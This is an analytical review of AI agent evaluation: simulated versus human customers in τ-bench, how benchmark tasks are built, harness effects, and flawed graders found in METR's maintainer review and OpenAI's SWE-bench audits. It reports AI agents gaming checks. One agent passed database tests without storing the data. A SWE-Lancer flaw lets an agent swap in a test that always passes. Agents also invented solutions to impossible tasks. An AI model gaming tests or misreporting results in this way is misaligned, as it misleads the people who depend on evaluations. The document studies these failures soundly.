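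With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, only 5 points less than with simulated users. The differences were much larger within the six difficulty levels, which grouped tasks by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five runs. The average absolute difference across the six levels was 15.1 points. The simulator made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the overall success rate.

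Part of this pattern arises because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to assign tasks to levels and to represent the simulated success rate. Some tasks fail all five runs through bad luck and would do better in new runs with the same simulator. If tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those with no success in five runs would have a true rate of 14% on average, still well below 30.8%. The same correction would lower the rate for moderate tasks only from 60% to 57%. Each level has just three tasks, so one unusual task can change the result considerably.

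### Differences between groups of users

The agent succeeded more often with some people than with others. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. In the other countries, they could recruit enough people only in the 18 to 34 age group.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
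|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It reached almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over, but this group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

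It is less clear whether dialect itself caused the American gap. Participants reported their own dialect, and the two groups also differed in race, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of other differences. But the agent made tool calls with wrong arguments in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group, which would fit with misunderstandings. Whatever the cause, a single simulated success rate can't match both groups, because their actual rates were 11 percentage points apart.

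### People playing a part

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who was at fault.

| Failed conversations with | Agent at fault | User at fault | Both at fault | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

They attribute the larger share of user errors to the ambiguity and misunderstandings that people naturally bring to a conversation. But the participants were carrying out somebody else's instructions, some of them complicated. One customer has $1,131 left on a card and has placed an order for more than $1,160. She wants to split the payment, failing that to cancel the most expensive item, failing that to switch everything to the cheapest version, and failing that to cancel the order. A participant who skips a step causes a failure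 that wouldn't occur with a real customer, who can't misread her own wishes.

Real customers may also be harder to serve because they can be vague about what they want, change their minds, or lose patience when their own money is involved. The success rates with human users in both studies could therefore be lower or higher than in a working shop. Zhou and colleagues probably had unusually careful participants, because they used GPT-5 to check the conversations and discarded those in which participants played their part badly.

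Known faults in τ-bench's tasks and grading add to the uncertainty. They matter less for the comparison between people and simulators than for the success rates themselves, because both faced the same tasks. But they would still distort the comparison if, for example, simulators tended to read an ambiguous instruction the way the grader expects and people didn't.

Each study also tested only one agent with people, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same, but they didn't test that agent with people. The experiments therefore can't show whether simulated customers rank two agents correctly, which depends on whether both agents' scores drop by about the same amount with people.

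Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used 351 recorded sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as apps, games and design assets. They had six user simulators replay these sessions with agents, and compared the resulting rankings of the agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that came closest to the real users' ranking was not the one that behaved most like those users, so realistic behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

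Replacing the simulator may also matter less when the agent needs little from the user. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a mobile-robot agent that asks the user to clarify which object it should find. A person's answers averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for a simulated user. The agent still succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with the person, compared with 29 with the simulator, and a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The extra failures mostly occurred when a short answer didn't distinguish the object from similar ones nearby.

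### Attempts to build a more realistic customer

The easiest remedy would be a better prompt for the simulator. Zhou and colleagues wrote one based on their findings and gave it to GPT-5-mini, which simulated the user on 50 tasks. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
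|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with dashes | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and less quick to reveal all its information, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion than before. The agent's success rates moved further from those with human users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that testing one prompt on 50 tasks doesn't prove that prompting can't work, but correcting several behaviours at once is evidently difficult.

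Seshadri and colleagues tried a smaller change, limiting polite phrases to one or two per conversation. The calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

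With the politeness prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. Seshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that the levels depend on the prompt, but the changes may be mostly noise. With only five runs per task, roughly 8 to 11 tasks would change level by chance if the test were repeated with the old prompt.

Training a simulator on human conversations has worked better. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions. It scored 93.2 on the error-reaction dimension of the User-Sim Index, almost the same as people (93.5), although DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly higher than it on the whole index.

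*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator partly on conversations whose human users had also recorded what they were thinking. It then rewarded the simulator for 13 awkward behaviours, such as adding requirements late or not answering a clarifying question. The simulator's calibration error was 0.069, slightly lower than the 0.081 between groups of people. On a version of the index without the survey component, it scored 80.2, compared with 91.8 for people. The 8-billion-parameter model from *OdysSim* scored 80.4 on this version but had a calibration error of 0.135, so the simulator with the less realistic success rates again got the higher overall score.

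The human figures behind these results may come from an older agent. Phan and colleagues report that their agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. But 63.6% is exactly the rate that GPT-5.2 achieved with people in the earlier study. If the team reused those conversations, part of the gap of 19 to 21 points comes from the newer agent. The low calibration error of *MIMESIS* would then mean that GPT-5.5 does as well with this simulator as GPT-5.2 did with people, and the simulator might be harder to deal with than a real customer.

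### A small check with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend still using simulated customers for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers would report whether the agents' ranking and the study's main conclusions stayed the same. Anyone who uses human conversations to improve a simulator should test it on different conversations.

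Cost is the main reason for this division of labour. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, a simulated customer cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation, while participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed about ten minutes per task. Developers can also rerun all their tests with simulators whenever they change the agent.

With 100 conversations with human users and a success rate near 64%, the margin of error is about 9 points in either direction. That is enough to detect that a simulator inflates the success rate by 14 points, but confirming that one agent is 3 points better than another would take about 4,000 conversations per agent, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same tasks.

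The choice of people matters as much as their number. If Seshadri and colleagues had recruited only speakers of Standard American English, they would have measured a success rate of 50.6%, almost the same as the 50% measured with simulated users, and would have missed that the same agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time with another group of customers.

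## Benchmark tasks compared with everyday requests

The people who played customers in τ-bench carried out tasks that researchers had written. Such tasks differ from what people ask agents to do at home or at work, because a request has to meet several conditions before it can go into a benchmark. An agent may succeed more or less often on requests that meet these conditions than on other requests.

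### How a request becomes a task

Suppose someone writes to an agent, "Can you sort out dinner for Friday?" A test designer can't use this request as it stands. It doesn't give the number of guests or the budget. Every suitable restaurant may be full. The answer depends on emails and earlier conversations that the designer doesn't have, and two people could reasonably disagree about whether the agent chose well. So the designer adds the missing details, makes sure at least one suitable restaurant has a table, puts the relevant files in one folder and decides in advance which choice counts as correct.

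Designers turn requests into benchmark tasks that are clear, solvable, self-contained and easy to grade. This makes the test fairer, but it also tends to make the tasks easier than the original requests, because the agent no longer has to ask what the user wants, admit that something can't be done or satisfy somebody's taste. People also bring easy requests to agents every day, but designers have a reason to leave these out, as the E-Bench team did, because a task that every agent solves is useless for comparing agents.

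Even if each task is realistic, the mix of simple and hard ones may not be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of simple requests and 40% of hard ones will succeed 80% of the time if four in five requests are simple, but only 50% of the time if four in five are hard. A company that knows its own mix can correct a test score by weighting the results:

$$S = \sum_d w_d\, s_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the share of the company's requests that belong to type $d$, and $s_d$ is the agent's success rate on that type. The correction fails if the test's tasks are easier or harder than the company's requests of the same type. For example, a refund request in a test may include the order number, which a real customer may have lost.

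### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

RealReplicaBench, a 2026 benchmark from the trading site Alibaba.com, bases its tasks on real use. According to the Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克 in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, its developers extracted 200,000 workflows from 1.6 million conversations, then derived about 2,000 with high commercial value. From these they picked 107 whose conditions they could reproduce and whose outcome a program could check.

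The last step applied the usual filters again, and only about 5% of the valuable workflows passed. The filters would probably have removed a negotiation with a supplier whose replies are unpredictable, or a request for a more appealing product description.

In one of the remaining tasks, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to use ten of the emails to work out the requirements for an aluminium laptop stand and find the cheapest qualified supplier out of 20. It also has to flag three suspicious requests to change a payment account, draft a reply and arrange a meeting. A program makes 42 checks in 23 groups, and a single failure means a score of 0.

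The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 65 of the 107 tasks (60.75%) in an open-source harness. Two models scored above 50% in that harness, and six did in the harness of Accio, Alibaba.com's commercial agent. *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, by Alibaba.com's president (Zhang, 2026), calls the benchmark CommerceAgentBench and gives a best score of 61.7%, which is one more task. It also reports that different models led in different categories, so a company that mainly handles returns should give more weight to tasks involving returns.

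Both figures apply to valuable, repeatable and checkable tasks that an agent does alone, and neither is a success rate for the 1.6 million conversations. As 数字生命卡兹克 points out, people and agents often do such work together in practice, which should raise the proportion they complete.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) started with about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped the requests by meaning, and the language model GPT-6.1 Sol examined 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups. It classified 233 groups as coherent and wrote a scenario for each. Developers built workspaces around such scenarios, with emails, receipts, spreadsheets and outdated notices. Reviewers then decided which of the finished tasks to keep, and the final benchmark has 100 tasks.

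This process preserves common topics but not their frequencies. Requests outside the largest groups could not be selected, and every task counts equally, however many requests its group contained. One round of review also considered difficulty, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Vincent Koc, the lead author, wanted tasks that "gave us good signals on how the models were performing", according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*. Such tasks are good for comparing models, but they may be harder than most users' requests. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

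These scores are low compared with those on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark on which the leading models pass more than 70% of tasks. 数字生命卡兹克 infers from such differences that agents that can solve problems are still far from being able to do a job. But the everyday tasks may be harder than the coding ones, or the grading stricter. The low scores don't show that tidy benchmarks overstate agents' abilities unless the messiness of real requests caused the drop.

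### How one missing detail fails a task

In a ShellBench task about a group dinner, the outcome can depend heavily on a single requirement. The agent has to find a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms a private party there that evening. Another has two branches, and the available table is at the more distant one. The user also wants the recommendation to name the files used to determine the budget and timing.

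Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts (28.6%) passed. In 331 others, the only fault was that the agent didn't name the required files. If the grader had ignored that fault, the pass rate would have been 91%. The user had asked for the files, so failing these attempts wasn't unfair, but someone who just wanted a table would have been happy with almost all of them.

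Ninety of the ShellBench tasks have a list of criteria, with a median of 7.5 per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. An agent that met each of eight criteria 94% of the time would pass only about 61% of tasks if its errors were independent. Rubio-Licht reports that omitted information accounted for 51% of failures on the benchmark, and that the agent had already found the information in 87% of those cases.

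In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) defends the strict rule by arguing that one missing requirement can decide whether work is ready to use. The argument is strongest for the 381 of 721 criteria that concern safety. In a task about a clinic appointment, for instance, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a time but must not reveal the entry in its reply. Revealing it would make the reply unacceptable even if the time were well chosen.

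### Conversations modelled on user logs

Strict grading also accounts for much of the low headline figure in Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*. The team, mostly from Tencent, looked for patterns in user logs and built a benchmark, WildToolBench, around three of them:

- Users combine several simple requests in one message, such as finding popular films and making a survey slide about them.
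- They leave out what they have already said. After asking about the weather in Beijing, a user just writes "How about Shanghai?"
- They move between tasks, follow-up questions and casual chat.

Language models generated conversations with these features, drawing on about 1,600 public APIs and using real user questions as examples. Experts then corrected the tool calls and rewrote messages that sounded too orderly. The final set has 256 conversations with four tasks each.

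The benchmark takes its patterns from real users but doesn't match how often they occur in real use. Every conversation includes hidden information and changes of task type, and the tasks are split equally among those that need one tool, several tools, a clarifying question or no tool. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the best of the 57 models, completed 95% of the tasks that needed no tool and 40% of those that needed several, and averaged 61% overall. It would have averaged about 72% if half of the tasks, instead of a quarter, had needed no tool.

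For whole conversations, no model exceeded 15%. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got all four tasks right in 14.5% of conversations. Its success rates on the first to fourth tasks were 78.1%, 63.7%, 52.0% and 50.4%, and multiplying them gives

$$0.781 \times 0.637 \times 0.520 \times 0.504 \approx 0.130$$

If a model's errors are independent, having to get all four tasks right is enough to explain the fall from 61% success on single tasks to about 14% on whole conversations. Such a model would need to succeed on 84% of single tasks to complete half of the conversations.

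The decline from the first task to the fourth is better evidence that realistic conversations are difficult, because only the later messages depend on earlier ones. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of missing information alone.

The grader compares an agent's tool calls with those the experts annotated. It accepts calls in any order that respects their dependencies, so an agent can look up two cities in either order. It doesn't accept a different choice of tool, even if the user would have received the same answer. Unnecessary calls made up 23% of Gemini 2.0 Thinking's errors and 32% of GPT-5's, and some of them may have only delayed the answer slightly.

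This could help explain why GPT-5 completed only 5.9% of conversations, half as many as the older GPT-4o. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, by contrast, Yu and colleagues list GPT-5 at 96.7% and GPT-4o at 25.1%. Perhaps realistic conversations exposed a weakness that τ²-bench had missed, or perhaps the grading rule penalised GPT-5's working style. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. The scores are also out of date, since the newest models tested came out in 2025.

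### Tasks from seven companies

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the tasks in *AlphaEval* from companies instead of user logs. They spent about a month with each of seven companies to learn what its agents had to do. One company that handles clinical data said it needed to convert Word documents into JSON, a structured data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent also had to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match those rules to form fields and check the constraints.

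The researchers and companies then cut self-contained tasks out of these longer processes. In the clinical example, they considered testing agents only on calculating the dates of patients' visits, instead of on building all the forms. Company experts supplied or checked the reference answers. This produced 94 tasks in six fields, including finance, healthcare and software.

Lu and colleagues deliberately left requirements vague where the companies had done so. Some of the purchasing problems have no solution because their constraints conflict. In most responses to these problems, the agent invented a solution instead of reporting the conflict. A benchmark that contains only solvable tasks would miss this failure.

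The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. Many tasks give partial credit, so the score isn't the percentage of tasks completed. The average score across all combinations ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

The low human-resources score is hard to interpret. In one task, the agent must pick six of 24 job applicants, and its score depends on how well its choices match the company's actual interview list. If that list also had six names, random picks would score 25 on average, so agents that scored around 30 would have done little better than chance. But another recruiter might also have disagreed with many of the company's choices. Testing human recruiters on the same task would show how much of the low score comes from the agent's judgement and how much from the ambiguity of the task.

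The harness had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code. Most of the loss came from finance, software and healthcare. Its finance score fell from 70.4 to 46.0, while its purchasing score fell by only 4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded some of the work and may have favoured its own answers over those of other models, but this can't easily explain a difference between two harnesses running the same model.

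Lu and colleagues ran the best combination three times and reported a 95% confidence interval of ±1.83 points, but that figure is one standard deviation. With only three runs, the interval should be about ±4.5 points, though the 11-point difference still looks real.

In ShellBench, the choice of harness affected individual models more than it affected the averages. The five harnesses' average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, which on its own appears to contradict the previous finding.

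| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEval | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 (Codex) | 64.4 (Claude Code) |
| AlphaEval | GPT-5.2 | 39.5 (Claude Code) | 54.9 (GitHub Copilot) |
| ShellBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 (Claude Code) | 64.7 (Hermes) |
| ShellBench | Muse Wonder Full | 38.1 (Claude Code) | 56.0 (Pi) |
| ShellBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.1 (Codex) | 49.3 (OpenClaw and Hermes) |

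Some models scored higher with Claude Code and others scored lower, so the effects partly cancelled out in its average. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the model matters more than the harness, although they conclude that the harness matters as much. Within Claude Code, the six models' scores differed by up to 25 points, while the largest difference between harnesses for one model was 15 points. A buyer still has to test the exact combination of model and harness, because an 11-point loss can easily outweigh one good model's lead over another.

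### The same kinds of task with and without complications

The most direct way to isolate the effect of messiness is to give agents tidy and messy versions of the same task. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with parts of a benchmark of 437 tasks. The tasks came from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Kaggle, from existing benchmarks, and from automatic generation. They include three complications that other benchmarks often leave out.

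Some tasks hide necessary information in files that also contain irrelevant material. Others provide only basic tools, such as a browser and a way to run code, so the agent must find any more specialised tools itself. To forecast China's GDP, for example, it has to find the World Bank's online data tools and combine them with its own code. Other tasks contain false details, as when someone trying to identify an anime misremembers parts of the plot.

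For the tidy versions, the researchers gave the agent the hidden information or the required tools, or removed the false details.

| Complication | GPT-5, tidy | GPT-5, messy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tidy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information hidden in files | 61.7% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Tools that the agent must find | 53.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| False details in the request | 48.2% | 40.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% |

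Each complication lowered GPT-5's success rate by 7 to 12 percentage points, so a test that leaves them out can overstate how well an agent will do. But GPT-5 also failed 38% to 52% of the tasks without complications. That was at least three quarters of its failure rate with a complication added, so most of its failures had some other cause, probably the difficulty of the work itself. Several complications in one request might lower its success rate further.

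The comparison for hidden information may not be well controlled, because the tidy and messy versions apparently contained different numbers of tasks. Both models' messy scores exactly fit three runs of 125 tasks, but no whole number of successes in 375 attempts gives GPT-5's tidy score of 61.67%. Some of the 12-point difference could therefore come from the choice of tasks. The smallest drop in the table, 2.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also be due to chance.

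AgentGym2 also has selection effects, because every answer is a short piece of text or a number. This leaves out requests for a report, a plan or a well-written email. The format does make grading very reliable, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with people 98.9% of the time. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on the whole benchmark, ahead of 14 other models, all of them now old.

### Work that benchmarks leave out

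Some kinds of work rarely appear in benchmarks. Researchers cited by Lu and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to all 1,016 occupations in a US government database. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming and neglect the occupations where most human labour and economic value lie. Agents' scores therefore provide little evidence about their performance in those occupations, though it may be no worse than in programming. AlphaEval fills some of the gaps but has no tasks from law or education.

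Lu and colleagues weighted AlphaEval's results by the cost of the human labour that each task would replace. Codex with Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher unweighted average than Claude Code with Gemini 3 Pro (53.5 against 50.8). After weighting, Codex was slightly behind, with work worth an estimated $86,000–129,000 against $89,000–133,000. These estimates are rough, and they treat a half-correct report as worth half the price, though a client might not value it that highly.

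Coverage of private use is also uneven. Koc and colleagues cite a Meta report that shopping was the most common use of its assistant Muse, which more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up within six weeks. In their own comparison of 27 benchmarks, only ShellBench and one other combine personal tasks with a large, realistic collection of files. For privacy reasons, they can't publish the 10.5 million requests behind ShellBench or summary statistics about them, so outsiders can't check how closely its 100 tasks match what those users wanted, or reweight the scores to fit.

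A company can at least calculate how much its uncertainty depends on the requests that a benchmark leaves out. If a share $c$ of its requests could have become benchmark tasks and the agent succeeds on a share $S_c$ of those, then its overall success rate $S$ must satisfy

$$c\,S_c \;\le\; S \;\le\; c\,S_c + (1-c)$$

With $c$ at 70% and $S_c$ at 80%, the overall rate could be from 56% to 86%. To narrow that range, the company would have to draw requests at random from its own records, without discarding the vague or impossible ones, and ask the people who made the requests whether the agent's work was useful.

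## Expert re-marking of work that passed the test

When people judge work that a benchmark has already graded, the task, the agent and the work stay the same, so any change in the success rate must come from the grading.

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept bad work, for example because its tests don't cover the case that a program gets wrong. It can also reject good work, for example because a test expects a function to have a name that the task never mentioned. Suppose that an agent does a share $p$ of its tasks properly, and that the grader accepts bad work with probability $a$ and rejects good work with probability $b$. The agent's score is then

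$$S = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

With $a$ at 20% and $b$ at 10%, the same grader overstates a weak agent's success rate and understates a strong one's:

| True success rate | Score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 83% |

The score in the middle row is nearly right, although 14% of the grader's verdicts are wrong. Measured differences between agents also shrink, so a true lead of 30 points becomes 21.

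### A database that stored nothing

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Berkeley, describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark had generated them in a predictable way from a starting number, called a seed, so the agent's program kept only the seed and recalculated each value when needed. In real use, it would have lost data such as customers' addresses, which can't be recalculated from a seed.

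Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. A requirement gap occurs when the written instructions omit or distort something people want. In this case, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, because that seemed too obvious to mention. A model gap is a difference between the conditions assumed in a test and those in the real world, where "model" means a description of the environment, not a language model. The test used predictable values, although real users can supply any value.

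A test that checks the written requirements more thoroughly can still miss what those requirements leave out. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut, but the requirements would still have been incomplete. Even a mathematical proof that the program met them would not have helped, because they didn't mention storage.

The team also describes an evaluation gap, where a grader accepts work that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions, usually because the tests cover too few cases. More tests can narrow this gap, and a proof can close it. The other two gaps need evidence from outside the test, such as what the people who wanted the software say or how it behaves in use. A second reviewer who relies on the same incomplete requirements may miss the same omission.

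### Would a maintainer accept the change?

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study that used such outside judgement. It recruited four maintainers (developers who decide which changes go into a software project) to review agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

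The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written for the same tasks and that the projects had merged into their code. METR didn't tell them where any change came from. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being ready to merge.

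They accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had once merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate would be

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

The automated score needs no such adjustment because every human-written change passes the tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers too.

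On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed would not be merged. Based on these averages, the share was about 60% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

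The unadjusted gap is the better guide to how often a change would pass a first review. The adjusted gap is better for comparing agents' work with human work, but it is less certain than METR's error margins suggest, because those margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human changes. That rate is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If the true rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. Some maintainers may also have recognised human changes that their projects had already merged, which would have raised the human acceptance rate and exaggerated the adjusted gap.

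### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted most of the rejections into three groups:

- **Code quality:** the change was wordy, for example, or didn't follow the project's conventions.
- **Damage to other code:** it fixed the problem but broke something else.
- **Core functionality:** it didn't properly fix the problem, or it had bugs of its own.

The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

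Some of these rejected changes could still be useful. Someone who needs a program to run tonight might be happy with a clumsy fix, but a maintainer has to work with the code for years. A change that doesn't solve the problem wouldn't help either person.

Adding more tests would probably catch only some of the rejected work, because ordinary tests don't measure whether code is easy to read. Krentsel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 7.8% of the solutions accepted by SWE-bench Verified failed the developers' own tests. That is far below the 42% that METR's maintainers would have rejected even after the adjustment, though the studies covered different agents, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

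### How far METR's result applies

METR doesn't claim to have found a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompts or a round of comments might have fixed many of the code quality problems. The study also covers only one harness and one benchmark.

The review differed from normal practice in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. The maintainers couldn't run the checks that projects normally apply to each change, although they knew the changes had passed automated tests. Two of METR's choices favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files, and it told the maintainers not to insist on new tests, which real projects often require.

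The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap shrank over time.

The models are also old by now. Some newer evidence comes from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark whose grading criteria come from maintainers of open-source projects. A solution gets 0 if it fails an essential criterion and otherwise earns a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. On the previous version, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%. The scores suggest that current models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks, though they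 aren't acceptance rates and Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

METR also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the automated tests. It found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI found many more such faults when it audited the same benchmark.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company created this human-checked subset of SWE-bench partly because the original tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of tasks in the subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks still had tests that rejected working solutions.

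One task concerned Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked what its code did. Another task came from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its developers had fixed three problems in one function at once, but the task described only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

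The audit implies that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty (59.4% of 27.6%). Epoch AI, a research organisation, had put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%, partly because maintainers had merged the original fixes. But a merged fix shows that one solution was good, and the tests could still reject a different correct solution.

OpenAI's and METR's findings are compatible. OpenAI selected tasks that models often failed, and those tasks are the most likely to have faulty tests. It also checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether particular rejected changes were good enough to merge. A change that fails an unfair test can still be bad. METR's result is also imprecise, since one in 27 is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

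### Faults that raise and lower the same score

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures. It leaves out any faults the filter missed, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in this way.

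Some faults make scores too low. Tests can require details that the task never specified, and a task description can omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Other faults make scores too high because the tests check too little and accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is possible only if the model passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because the model guessed or remembered a detail that the task didn't give. Removing the broken tasks could raise one model's score and lower another's. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

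### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Other kinds of agent benchmarks have this problem too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks against two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the agent has completed the task. Seven benchmarks violated task validity, and seven violated outcome validity. All ten also had weaknesses in how they reported results.

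The team tested the faults by experiment. These are some of the largest effects:

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes tasks that call for no change | Scores 38% without doing any work |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can replace the tests with one that always passes | Can score 100% without doing any work |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | Score about 31 points too high |
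| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant text and sometimes accepts an empty reply | Score 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | The grader looks for parts of web pages that have since changed | Score 28 points too low |

The τ-bench grader can't distinguish an agent that has read the rules and correctly refused from one that has done nothing, because both leave the database unchanged. Real agents may have passed some of these tasks by refusing correctly, so the result doesn't mean that their scores were 38 points too high. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on these tasks, less than the agent that did nothing.

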